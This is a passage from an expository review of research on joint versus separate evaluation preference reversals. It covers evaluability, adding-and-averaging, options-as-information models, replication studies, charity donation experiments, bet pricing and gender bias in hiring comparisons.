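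Justifiability can produce a reversal even if both attributes are perfectly easy to evaluate. Suppose a candidate has more experience than his rival, which is worth $3,000 to an employer in either mode, but her prejudice lowers his salary by $4,000 when she sees him alone. She then offers him $1,000 less than a similar employer offers the rival when seeing only the rival. If comparing the two candidates makes her notice the prejudice and halve its effect, she offers him $1,000 more than the rival in joint evaluation. The earlier evaluability model allows no reversal when e equals 1, because in that model the easy attribute has the same effect in both modes.

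The justifiability explanation is similar to the want/should explanation but easier to test. A researcher can ask people beforehand whether they think an attribute should influence the decision, without having to judge what they secretly want.

### Adding and averaging

Reversals among experts challenge evaluability in a different way. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, asked law professors to evaluate candidates for academic jobs. Adding publications in middle-tier journals to a CV that already had a higher-tier publication lowered evaluations when professors saw the candidate alone, but raised them when professors saw two candidates side by side.

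Weaver and Garcia propose that people average the items in separate evaluation and add them in joint evaluation. Suppose a top publication is worth 9 points and a middling one is worth 5. A candidate with one of each has an average of 7 and a total of 14, while a candidate with only the top publication has an average and a total of 9. Professors would therefore rate the shorter CV higher when they see each CV alone, but prefer the longer one when they see both together.

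The evaluability hypothesis gives little reason to expect this result, because law professors should know how to judge law journals. Hsee had predicted that his ice cream effect would be weaker among ice cream sellers for the same reason. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that even experts may find the overall strength of a CV hard to judge, but this would weaken the hypothesis, since almost any expert judgment could then count as hard.

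Averaging also explains the dinnerware study, in which people in separate evaluation offered less for 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones than for 24 intact pieces. Adding eight plain but undamaged mugs to a fine set would test averaging against the explanation based on broken pieces. Averaging predicts that the price would fall because the mugs are worse than the rest, while the other explanation gives no reason for a fall, since the set would still be complete.

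In another of their four studies, Weaver and Garcia found that each mildly favourable item raised evaluations by a similar amount in joint evaluation and lowered them by a similar amount in separate evaluation. The separate result differs slightly from a literal average, which falls by less with each added item. If the first item is worth 9 and each extra item is worth 5, the average goes from 9 to 7, then to about 6.3 and 6. With only a few items, though, a flattening curve is hard to tell from a straight line. "Averaging" may be best understood as describing the direction of the effect.

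Their last study traced the effect to a change in reference points between the two modes. A professor who sees a single CV may judge its weaker items against its best one, while a professor who sees two CVs may ask what one candidate has that the other lacks. A weaker extra publication would then hurt a candidate judged alone but help in a side-by-side comparison.

### When the other product becomes the standard

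Reference points can also change how attractive both options look. In *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?* (1998), Hsee and Leclerc imagine one shop that sells both Braun and Krups coffeemakers, which are similar in quality, and two shops that each sell only one of the brands. Buyers in the single-brand shops compare the coffeemaker with a natural reference, such as the average coffeemaker. Buyers in the shop with both brands rely less on that reference and compare the two with each other.

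Two machines that are both better than average look less impressive side by side than alone, while two that are both worse than average look better side by side. Hsee gives the example of a free holiday in Paris or Hawaii. Most people would be happy with either, but someone who has to choose notices that Paris has no Waikiki Beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower. Chicago Booth reports that the six experiments used different product categories and types of reference information, and that the pattern appeared both in how attractive people found the products and in how likely they were to buy them.

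A small model shows why this mechanism changes the appeal of both options without reversing their order. Let A and B be the quality of the two products and r the natural reference. In separate evaluation, their appeal is A − r and B − r. In joint evaluation, suppose buyers replace a fraction c of the natural reference with the other product. The joint appeal of each product is then:

A − [(1 − c)r + cB] = (A − r) + c(r − B)

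B − [(1 − c)r + cA] = (B − r) + c(r − A)

If both products are better than r, both lose appeal. But subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 + c)(A − B), which has the same sign as A − B, so the better product stays ahead. Suppose the average coffeemaker scores 50, the Braun 80 and the Krups 78, and c is one half. The Braun's appeal falls from 30 to 16 and the Krups's from 28 to 13, so the Braun's lead grows from 2 to 3.

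Evaluability predicts that the gap between options will change, but it does not explain why both would move in the same direction, so Hsee and colleagues treat Hsee and Leclerc's result as a separate effect. This effect can still change decisions, since a buyer who would have bought either coffeemaker on its own may buy neither when they are shown together. Hsee and Leclerc advised companies to launch two good digital cameras separately and two poor ones together.

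However, the buyer might also infer from seeing a second good coffeemaker that good ones are common, in which case she would be right to find each one less special.

### Options as information

Sher and McKenzie developed this idea into a general explanation in *Options as Information* (2014). Researchers often call a joint-separate reversal irrational because it violates procedure invariance, the principle that different ways of eliciting preferences should produce the same ranking. Sher and McKenzie objected that the principle assumes people have the same information under each procedure. Someone unfamiliar with an attribute learns about it from the options she sees, and she learns more from two options than from one.

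McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, describe evaluation in two stages. The judge first uses the options to update her beliefs about how the attribute varies in the world. She then evaluates each option in light of those beliefs. If the options lead two people to different beliefs, their evaluations can differ even though both care about the same things.

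Sher and McKenzie tested this with a version of Hsee's hiring problem. One programmer had a grade point average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in YT, a fictitious language. The other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. Undergraduates set a salary for one or both candidates, and their answers showed the usual reversal. They also estimated the low, average and high number of YT programs written by people competing for the job. Their estimates varied widely depending on which candidates they had seen, shifting toward those candidates' numbers.

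The researchers then gave each student's estimates to a new participant as background information, and each new participant set a salary for only one candidate. The candidate with more experience received higher salaries when the estimates came from students who had seen both candidates, and the candidate with better grades received higher salaries when the estimates came from students who had seen one. The new participants therefore reproduced the reversal without comparing two candidates. They all made the same kind of judgment but had different information about the other applicants.

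The reasoning is easy to follow with a simple version of Bayesian learning. Suppose an employer's existing knowledge is worth k earlier applicants who had written m programs on average. She now sees a candidate who has written x programs, and judges him by how far he exceeds her updated estimate of the average:

x − (k·m + x)/(k + 1) = [k/(k + 1)]·(x − m)

The candidate pulls her estimate towards x, so he looks more ordinary than he is. When different employers each see one of two candidates, only k/(k + 1) of the gap in experience affects their judgments. An employer who sees both judges them against a single estimate, so the whole gap counts.

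The fraction k/(k + 1) takes the place of e in the reversal inequality. It is 0 for an employer who knows nothing and 0.75 for one whose knowledge is equivalent to seeing three earlier applicants. In the earlier invented example, the reversal disappeared once e passed about 0.63, which requires knowledge equivalent to seeing fewer than two applicants. In this model, low evaluability results from sensible learning from a tiny sample, and the employer never changes how much she values experience.

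This also means that the two accounts agree about most of Hsee's experiments. For instance, both predict that telling people the range of an attribute will remove a reversal. They should differ when the judge has reason to think the other option is unusual. Suppose the employer learns that the candidate with 10 programs comes from a firm where hardly anyone uses YT. His experience is now a poor guide to that of other applicants, so on Sher and McKenzie's account, seeing him should affect the experienced candidate's salary less. But if direct comparison makes experience easier to judge, 70 programs should still look like a lot next to 10.

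The experiment with the new participants is strong evidence that inferences are enough to cause a reversal, but it doesn't rule out a further effect of comparison when both candidates are present. The estimates may also be biased, because students made them after setting salaries. A student who had just offered a candidate a low salary may have guessed that other applicants were better partly to justify the offer.

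A reasonable inference can still be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues emphasise that unrepresentative options can mislead people, which matters when deciding which judgment to trust. They test for rationality by checking whether the options affect people's preferences as one would predict from how the options affect beliefs and how those beliefs affect preferences.

The account can also explain stranger patterns than a joint-separate reversal. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) asked people to choose between pairs of sound systems with three made-up attributes, on which nobody could have prior knowledge:

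| Attribute | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range (mill) | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth (sones) | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power (phons) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A is better than B on two attributes, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Someone who weights the attributes about equally, and who learns what is normal from the pair in front of her, should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she has forgotten the earlier pairs, each choice follows from a consistent ranking based on what she knows at that moment, even though the choices form a cycle and seem irrational because no fixed ranking could produce them. A third of the participants showed statistically significant cycles of this kind. In a second task, where some values were missing, more than half did. But people who count which system is better on more attributes would also choose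 in a cycle, so the table on its own is a weaker test of inference than the hiring experiment.

McKenzie and colleagues say that their explanation of joint-separate reversals depends on people being unfamiliar with at least one attribute. It therefore fits the dictionaries, the programmers and the CD changers well. It fits less well with MBA students judging salaries and law professors judging journals, because they had little to learn from a second option. It doesn't explain reversals involving prejudice, unless seeing a second candidate teaches the employer that group membership is irrelevant.

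### Does this cover dominated options?

An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every relevant way and better in at least one. The US National Science Foundation funded the options-as-information project to reinterpret both evaluability reversals and the effects of adding dominated options to a menu. In the attraction effect, people choose between two products that each have an advantage. When a researcher adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other, the product that beats the decoy becomes more popular. Under most theories of rational choice, this should not happen, because nobody should want the decoy.

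Wernerfelt suggested in 1995 that buyers may learn from the decoy what is available on the market. A buyer who knows that she cares more about quality than most people do, but doesn't know what counts as high quality, can use the menu to find out. Prelec and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 1997. Participants compared their own tastes with other people's, then estimated how good each product in sets of two or three was relative to the market. From these answers, the researchers predicted how much a third product should change a rational buyer's choice. When the participants made their choices a week later, the third product changed them somewhat more than predicted, but inference accounted for most of the effect.

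A decoy can also help people who aren't learning about a market. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) considers people who can calculate an option's expected value only roughly, but can also see, with some errors, which option is higher on each attribute. Adding a decoy gives them more of these comparisons. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* illustrates the idea with three gambles that are equally likely to be the best, as far as someone who knows nothing about them can tell. If she learns only how they rank on each attribute, she can work out which one probably has the highest expected value.

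Hsee's ice cream and dinnerware studies are harder to explain this way, because people valued the dominated option more in separate evaluation. The ice cream result still isn't too hard to explain, since a buyer who doesn't know the usual serving size might infer it from the cup, and she no longer needs that clue once she sees both servings.

The dinnerware result is harder to explain, because people who saw only the larger set knew that it contained 31 intact pieces and could have thrown the broken ones away. They might have inferred that complete 40-piece sets were normally on sale and refused to pay much for a damaged one, or suspected that the shop had handled the whole set carelessly. But participants in joint evaluation saw the same broken pieces and offered almost $9 more for the set than those who saw it alone, so that suspicion would have to disappear when people also saw an intact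 set. Sher and McKenzie's hiring experiment can't resolve this, since each programmer was better than the other in one respect. Repeating the experiment with the dinnerware would show whether people's beliefs about normal sets are enough to reverse the prices.

### When only the answer format changes

Neither options as information nor evaluability can explain a reversal between two groups who see the same options, because both groups get the same information and can make the same comparisons. This happened in Nowlis and Simonson's microwave study, where choices favoured the cheaper Goldstar and ratings favoured the more expensive Panasonic. The answer format alone must have changed how much weight people gave to price and brand.

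Nowlis and Simonson explained this by extending the compatibility principle, which holds that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the kind of answer people have to give. The principle is the standard explanation for why people pricing a bet give so much weight to the money they could win. Nowlis and Simonson distinguished comparative attributes, such as price, from enriched ones, such as brand. Buyers can compare two prices exactly, and choosing involves comparison, so price gains weight in a choice. A brand name means something by itself, so it gains weight when people rate each product.

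The other well-known principle about answer formats, the prominence principle, explains the microwave result less easily. It came from a 1988 study in which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the first. Other participants saw the same pair with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied that they would have preferred the second. The researchers concluded that the more important attribute, here technical skill, counts for more in a choice than in this matching task. If people consider quality the most important attribute of a microwave, then by the same reasoning they should choose the Panasonic, but Nowlis and Simonson found the opposite. The principle would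 explain that result only if price mattered more to people than quality.

Neither principle explains reversals in which everyone answers the same question, such as how much they would pay for a CD changer. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat answer format and evaluation mode as separate causes that often occur together. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found that both had effects in three studies with 500 participants. Participants judged the ethics of funding cancer treatments that offered either better survival or less suffering. They gave more priority to survival in matching than in choice or rating, and more in joint than in sequential evaluation. Lemli and Landy expected no consistent difference between choice and rating, because many earlier studies had presented options together for choices and one at a time for ratings.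 This is a fair criticism of those studies, but it does not apply to the microwave example.

The two causes remain hard to separate in the classic experiments with bets. Schmeltzer and colleagues' gambles suggest that comparison matters even when people set prices. But in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, making the bets easier to compare during pricing didn't shrink the gap between prices and choices. The compatibility principle would predict this, since people still have to answer in money. Schneider, Deck, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, varied both factors in one experiment, using sets of 16 options with an objectively correct ranking. Participants ranked the options more accurately when they saw them together. They were also more accurate with choices than with ratings of happiness, and least accurate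 with hypothetical prices.

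## How well do the reversals replicate, and where do they fail?

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated Hsee's hiring study with 896 people, eight times as many as he had. Seeing both programmers changed what people would pay them, as Hsee had found, but it didn't reverse the ranking. In later studies, evaluation mode usually shifts preferences in the expected direction, but a full reversal, with a clear preference in each mode, is less common.

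### The hiring study

Wong and Feldman's paper is a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two candidates were the same as in Hsee's study, but the salaries were new. People picked one of 11 options, from $50,000 or less to $150,000 or more, in steps of $10,000. About 300 people saw both candidates, and about 300 saw each one alone. Their average answers, counted in steps up the scale, were:

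| Evaluation mode | 70 programs, average of 3.0 | 10 programs, average of 4.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3.89 | 4.94 | −1.05 |
| Joint | 4.80 | 4.90 | −0.10 |

The candidate with better grades led by roughly $10,500 in separate evaluation and $1,000 in joint evaluation. Wong and Feldman measured these gaps with g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. The value of g was 0.47 in separate evaluation and 0.05 in joint evaluation, where the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = .58).

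This supports Hsee's explanation quite well. Comparison raised the experienced candidate by almost a full step and left the other about the same, so experience, which was hard to judge alone, gained influence, and grades didn't. Wong and Feldman noted that the confidence intervals for the two gaps didn't overlap, but they didn't test the difference between the gaps. Hsee's formula, applied to their averages and standard deviations, gives a t of at least 3.0, however closely each person's two answers in the joint group were related, so the effect of evaluation mode is very unlikely to be due to chance.

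The study doesn't confirm that people prefer the experienced candidate when they see both. Hsee's evidence for this was weak. His joint group favoured experience by 0.38 on a similar measure of effect size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 in favour of experience to 0.08 in favour of grades. The new estimate falls just inside that interval. The preference in separate evaluation shrank much more clearly, from 1.28 to 0.47, which is below the original interval's lower bound. Hsee had fewer than 40 people in each group, and small published studies often overstate effects.

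A missing reversal doesn't refute the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts which attribute will gain influence but not how much people value it. Wong and Feldman's participants seem to have valued one candidate's lead in experience about as much as the other's lead in grades. Wong and Feldman think the most likely reason is that views about programmers have changed since the 1990s. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

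They also wondered whether the five-point grade scale had confused people. Hsee's students knew it well, but Americans now mostly grade out of four. Confusion could explain why the preference weakened in separate evaluation, because a 4.9 is less impressive to someone unsure of the scale. It explains the result in joint evaluation less well, because anyone who saw both candidates could tell that 4.9 was much better than 3.0.

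The joint test also wrongly treated the two ratings as coming from different people, although each person in that group rated both candidates. A paired test would have been more sensitive, but it couldn't have shown a reversal because the candidate with better grades was still rated slightly higher.

The hiring study was one of seven that Wong and Feldman repeated, and they found support for six. The seven studies were about choice bracketing, which is whether people make several decisions together or one at a time, so the six shouldn't count as successes for joint-separate reversals. In one study, people made two decisions: between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, which is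 $10 worse either way than the opposite pair. Only 3% took the better pair, compared with 93% of people who saw the combined outcomes written out. This is a huge effect, but people in both conditions could compare the options within each decision. The conditions differed in whether people had to add up the consequences themselves.

### Less is better

The less-is-better effect has a stronger record, at least in separate evaluation. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to reproduce 28 findings, including the gift experiment with the $45 scarf and the $55 coat. It tested each finding in roughly half of its 125 samples, which together contained 15,305 people from 36 countries. Fifteen findings held up in the original direction, among them the scarf result. But the gift experiment has no joint condition, so it can't show a reversal.

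Vonasch and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated more of the experiments by Hsee (1998), including ones with a joint condition. They describe their replication as mostly successful. The effect sizes for separate evaluation, from 403 participants, appear in SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the summary of a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The measure is d, which is nearly the same as g:

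| Experiment | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream with amounts | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 |

If people's answers roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means a random person who saw the 7 oz serving would outbid a random person who saw the 8 oz one about 59% of the time. The figure is about 70% for the dinnerware. For the gifts, someone who imagined getting the scarf would give the higher generosity rating about 76% of the time. So the ice cream effect is now fairly small, while the other two are still large.

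The joint results were weaker, although almost any theory predicts that people who see 8 oz of ice cream next to 7 oz of the same brand will offer more for the 8 oz. In the talk, this comparison is the control condition, and the argument that people make a mistake in separate evaluation depends on it. If people who see both servings don't clearly prefer the larger one, it is harder to say that people who saw only the larger one undervalued it. Perhaps many people typed the same price twice because an extra ounce is so little and they weren't going to get any ice cream. The joint result would then be a poor measure of what people want, rather than evidence that they are indifferent to quantity.

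In 2002, the economist John List tested the effect with real money in a field experiment at a sports card market. He took bids on either ten good baseball cards or the same ten plus three of lower value. People who saw only one bundle bid more for the ten cards than for the thirteen, while people who saw both bid more for the thirteen. The result matches the dinnerware study, but here people were spending their own money on things they had come to buy. This is evidence against the idea that less-is-better effects come only from careless answers to hypothetical questions.

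### Charities and fundraisers

Donors often hear about charities one at a time, so charitable giving is a natural place to look for reversals. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola and colleagues tested a trade-off between a charity's overhead, the share of donations it spends on administration, and the number of lives it saved. They expected overhead to be easy to judge because it is a proportion, whereas few people know how many lives $1,000 should save.

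Researchers asked 94 Americans how much they would give to one or both of two charities. Out of every $1,000, the more effective charity spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives. Among people who saw only one charity, the average offer was $254 for the charity with lower overhead and $156 for the more effective one (p = .021). People who saw both offered an average of $102 to the charity with lower overhead and $310 to the more effective one (p < .001). Both preferences were significant, so this is a full reversal by the strict standard, which the hiring and dictionary studies did not meet.

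One detail of the study's design probably exaggerated the effect. People who saw both charities could give no more than $500 in total, so giving to one could leave less for the other, while people who saw one charity could give it the whole $500. This made the joint question a bit like a choice between the charities, which could have widened the gap in donations in joint evaluation. It doesn't explain why people gave more to the more effective charity.

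Caviola and colleagues then ran a larger version with 201 people in seven groups. Three charities saved five lives per $1,000 and had different overheads. A fourth saved only two lives and had an overhead of 5%. The average donations were:

| Overhead of the charity saving five lives | Donation when seen alone | Donation when seen with the less effective charity | Donation to the less effective charity beside it |
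|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

People who saw only the less effective charity offered it $316, slightly more than others offered the charity that had the same overhead but saved five lives. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .50), so saving more than twice as many lives had no detectable effect on donations when people saw only one charity.

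The researchers count a reversal for each of the three pairs. The clearest involves the charity with 30% overhead, which received $124 less than the less effective charity in separate evaluation but $151 more in joint evaluation. With equal overheads, the preference in separate evaluation was too weak to establish, and at 90% overhead, the preference in joint evaluation was just short of statistical significance (p = .064).

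The table also shows that people still cared about overhead in joint evaluation, although they gave more weight to lives saved than in separate evaluation. The more effective charity's lead fell from $298 to $80 as its overhead rose, even though people could see how effective each charity was. This suggests that they didn't value low overhead only as a sign of effectiveness. All the donations were hypothetical, and each group had only about 29 people.

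Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024), in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, found another full reversal, in fundraising. In their second experiment, participants read about one or both of two schoolgirls who each had to sell 100 candy bars for a sports team. One girl had two bars left and the other had 32. The 273 participants who passed an attention check rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy a bar.

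People who saw only one girl were more likely to buy from her if she was close to her target than if she was far from it (5.78 against 5.33, p = .04). People who saw both girls were more likely to buy from the one far from her target (5.90 against 4.73, p < .001). The preference in separate evaluation is only just significant, but it agrees with earlier research in which people tried harder, or gave more, as a goal came closer.

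Reversals usually involve a trade-off between two attributes, but the two girls differed in only one number, which gave people two opposing reasons. A girl with two bars left is close to success, which makes helping her satisfying, but she also needs less help. Habib and colleagues argue that comparison makes need easier to judge. In their first experiment, which used two food charities, 52% of people who saw both mentioned need when they explained their decision, compared with 17% and 23% of those who saw only one. People may not report their reasons accurately, but this is more direct evidence than most studies of reversals provide.

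The effect was weaker when real money was involved. In the experiment with food charities, 287 people said how to divide £100, and the researchers paid out the money according to one randomly chosen answer. People who saw both charities gave about £65 to the one far from its target and £35 to the one close to it. People who saw only one charity could split the money between it and any other charity, and they gave the two charities similar amounts, £56 and £51 (p = .26).

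In another experiment, 586 people could keep a 50p bonus or donate it to a UNICEF project that had raised 10%, 50% or 90% of its target. Those who saw all three projects gave an average of 16p to the one that had raised least and 8p to each of the others. Those who saw only one project gave an average of 26p to 28p, whichever project it was. Comparing the options created a preference in both experiments but did not reverse one, because people who saw a single option showed no opposite preference.

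Even the candy bar reversal depended on the question asked. When the researchers asked what people would do with a single dollar, about two-thirds of those who saw only one girl said they would buy from her, and which girl they saw made little difference. Among those who saw both, 56% said they would buy from the girl further behind and 29% from the other. In separate evaluation, goal progress may affect people too weakly to show up reliably on measures that record only whether they give.

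### Cancer treatments

Lemli and Landy found a similar shift in judgments of medical ethics, but only 126 of their 500 participants were in the study that varied evaluation mode. Those 126 rated how ethical it was to fund treatment programmes for an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom such as migraine or chest pain.

When people saw the two programmes together, they rated the one that saved more patients as more ethical (d = 0.49), and the difference was significant for eight of the nine pairs. When people saw the programmes one at a time, they rated the two about equally (d = 0.02), and none of the nine differences was significant. Lemli and Landy had predicted that people would favour relieving the symptom when they saw the programmes separately, which would have been a reversal. Instead, preferences shifted from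 indifference to favouring survival.

This evaluation was sequential, since each person rated all 18 programmes. Lemli and Landy therefore argue that their design makes a reversal harder to find, and that separate groups would probably have shown a larger effect. This is reasonable, but they also chose their materials in a way that made a reversal easier to find. They ran two small pretests, with 63 and 62 people, to find symptoms that led people to prefer relief in sequential evaluation and survival rates that led people to prefer survival in joint evaluation. Even so, only the preference for survival appeared in the main study. Some of the symptoms may have produced a preference for relief in the pretest by chance.

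Lemli and Landy also excluded almost half of the 249 people they had recruited, because they failed a warm-up question in which one programme saved more lives and also relieved the symptom. This left 77 people in the sequential group and 49 in the joint group. If the groups started out the same size, the question removed more people from the joint group, which could have made the groups differ in other ways. However, the results were much the same when Lemli and Landy included everyone.

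### Choosing and pricing bets

The evidence is most contradictory for the classic experiments with bets, in which people choose the safer bet but then set a higher price on the riskier one. Schmeltzer and colleagues concluded from their two experiments that people's preferences depend on whether they can compare the bets, not on whether they choose or set a price. If so, the classic reversal is a joint-separate reversal.

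López-Pérez and Spiegelman tested a closely related idea in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. They reasoned that people pricing a bet may have forgotten the one they earlier compared it with. If this causes reversals, reminding people of the other bet should reduce them and distracting people should increase them. In the experiment, 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier chose between the bets in each of three pairs and priced all six. In one pair, the safer bet paid €8 with probability 29/30 and the riskier one paid €24 with probability 10/30.

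The main conditions differed in how easily people could remember the other bet. In the baseline condition, people chose between the two bets in a pair and priced each one in immediate succession. Other participants did 40 seconds of mental arithmetic after the first of these tasks. A third group drew each bet on paper as they met it and wrote down their answers, so they could look back. In a smaller fourth group, the tasks for all three pairs came in random order. The share of pairs in which people chose the safer bet but gave the riskier one a higher price was:

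| Condition | Participants | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 101 | 13.9% |
| Arithmetic between tasks | 93 | 16.1% |
| Written record | 96 | 19.4% |
| Random order | 35 | 22.9% |

The written record produced significantly more reversals than the baseline, although it should have produced the fewest if people reverse because they forget the other bet. The arithmetic and the random order made no significant difference. López-Pérez and Spiegelman concluded that forgetting isn't a major cause of the classic reversal.

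This contradicts Schmeltzer and colleagues less than it seems to. They changed whether people evaluated gambles in pairs or one at a time, whereas López-Pérez and Spiegelman always asked for the price of one bet at a time and changed how easily people could recall the other. All of López-Pérez and Spiegelman's conditions were therefore forms of sequential evaluation. The written record could not help people who had to price a bet before seeing the other one. People with a drawing of a bet on the desk also might not compare the two, but a question about both bets at once makes the comparison hard to avoid.

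The baseline reversal rate was also low, which left little room for a reduction. In most earlier experiments, people made all their choices in one block and set all their prices in another, so they were unlikely to remember which bets belonged together. Here, even people in the baseline condition had usually just seen the other bet, and they reversed in fewer than one pair in seven. López-Pérez and Spiegelman calculated that their samples could reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, so the written record could have removed every reversal without producing a difference that large. The lack of a reduction is therefore less informative, but the low baseline doesn't explain why reversals went up.

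Other experiments have come closer to showing people the second bet while they price the first. López-Pérez and Spiegelman describe one that tracked eye movements and sometimes displayed a close variant of the rival bet. People who paid attention to the variant set lower prices on the riskier bets, as one would expect if comparison matters, but not by enough to change the rate of reversals. In an experiment by Guo, which they also cite, the classic reversal was much more common than its opposite when people didn't know the other bet. So comparison probably contributes to the classic reversal but is unlikely to explain all of it. The answer format may well account for much of the rest.

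People in the written-record experiment played one of the bets they had favoured for real money and earned €12.71 on average, including €4 for turning up, so the reversals that remained weren't just careless answers to hypothetical questions. Two-thirds of participants never showed the classic reversal, and the 14 who showed it in all three pairs accounted for a quarter of these reversals.

López-Pérez and Spiegelman suspect that comparison helps only when it is simple. Someone who prices a one-in-three chance of €24 and then a two-in-three chance of €24 can see that the second bet should get the higher price. Comparing a one-in-three chance of €24 with a near-certain €8 helps her much less, because she still has to decide how much the extra risk matters.

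## Is the joint or the separate judgment the better one?

A reversal alone doesn't show which judgment is mistaken. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) distinguish between internal inconsistency, where preferences change with something that shouldn't matter, and substantive inconsistency, where people fail to choose what is best for them. They class joint-separate reversals as internal inconsistency. To say that one judgment is better, a researcher needs an outside measure of what is best, such as how well the chosen candidate performs or how happy the chosen product makes its owner.

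### What comparison reveals

The simplest argument for joint evaluation is that it exposes options nobody should want. In the less-is-better studies, people offered more for the smaller serving of ice cream only when they couldn't see the larger one. Comparison also shows people what they give up by following a preference. A donor who sees only a charity with low overhead doesn't know that another could save more than twice as many lives with the same money. After comparing the two, she may still prefer low overhead, but she'll know that her choice could save fewer lives.

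The donor example depends on a view about what people should care about. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested joint evaluation against a measure that requires no such view. The study was published in a journal in 2016, but the figures here come from their 2012 working paper.

In the first stage, 180 students did two rounds of a task. Eighty added up sets of five two-digit numbers, and the other 100 looked for words in a grid of letters. In the second stage, students playing employers chose one of these people and earned $1 for each correct answer that person had given in round 2. The employers knew a candidate's sex and round 1 score, plus some filler details. They could also turn down the candidates and take someone at random from the pool, which they knew had averaged 10 correct answers in round 1.

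Every candidate had scored either 10 or 9. In separate evaluation, employers saw one candidate. In joint evaluation, they saw a man and a woman, one with each score. Bohnet and colleagues picked the two tasks because many people believe that men are better at maths and women are better with words. Among these students, sex didn't significantly predict round 2 scores in either task, but round 1 scores did. The employers' choices in the maths task included a clear reversal:

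| Candidate | Chosen in separate evaluation | Chosen in joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, 66% of employers who saw only a candidate of the sex favoured by the stereotype chose that candidate. In joint evaluation, 32% chose the candidate of the favoured sex and 31% chose the other candidate. Bohnet and colleagues also report that about 51% of employers chose the below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because employers had two options in separate evaluation and three in joint evaluation. But random choice would have lowered the share only from 50% to 33%, which is still far above 8%.

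The main analysis covers 202 employers who saw one candidate and 126 who saw two. In separate evaluation, scoring 10 rather than 9 raised a candidate's probability of being chosen by about 10 percentage points, which could have been chance. In joint evaluation, it raised that probability by 46 points. Belonging to the favoured sex raised that probability by about 17 points in separate evaluation and 1 point in joint evaluation.

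The change in the effect of performance was clearly significant. The change in the effect of sex was significant only at the .10 level, and not even at that level when the analysis allowed both effects to change. The study is therefore strong evidence that comparison makes employers consider performance, and weaker evidence that it makes them ignore sex.

### Why did comparison help the better candidate?

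Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people judge a single candidate intuitively but think more carefully when they compare candidates. The other is that a second candidate gives employers more evidence about whether the stereotype is true, much as in the options-as-information account.

They set out the second explanation in a model. Suppose an employer believes that men beat the average of 10 by h points in maths and that women fall short of it by h. Let σ² be the variance of individual scores and τ² the employer's uncertainty about h, also expressed as a variance. A woman who scored exactly 10 is evidence that h is 0, so after seeing her alone, the employer's estimate of h shrinks to

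hσ²/(σ² + τ²)

This is still positive, so the employer expects her to do slightly worse than a random draw and turns her down. If the employer also sees a man who scored 9, his score is evidence that men fall below the average, and the estimate becomes

(hσ² − τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

This is negative if τ² is greater than hσ². The employer then expects the woman to do better than a random draw and chooses her.

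The model works only for employers so unsure of the stereotype that they hardly hold it at all. Scores in the maths task had a standard deviation of about 3.1. If an employer thought that men averaged 10.5 and women 9.5, her estimate of h would be half a point. The standard deviation around that estimate would have to be more than 2 points before one pair of candidates could change her mind.

The model also does not easily explain the 65% who chose a man with a score of 9 over a random draw from a pool averaging 10. They must have had a very strong stereotype, put little weight on his own score, or disliked leaving the choice to chance. Some evidence supports the last possibility, since employers more willing to take risks chose the random draw more often. Learning is probably only part of the explanation. Li and Hsee's idea of justifiability may be another, because an employer who sees both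 scores can tell that she would be picking the weaker candidate.

A further experiment, with separate evaluation only, suggests that the bias came from beliefs about ability. Bohnet and colleagues told 110 employers the candidate's round 2 score, which determined the employers' pay. The employers chose candidates of the favoured and unfavoured sex at similar rates, 46% and 43%. If the bias had come from disliking the idea of a woman doing maths, the gap should have remained.

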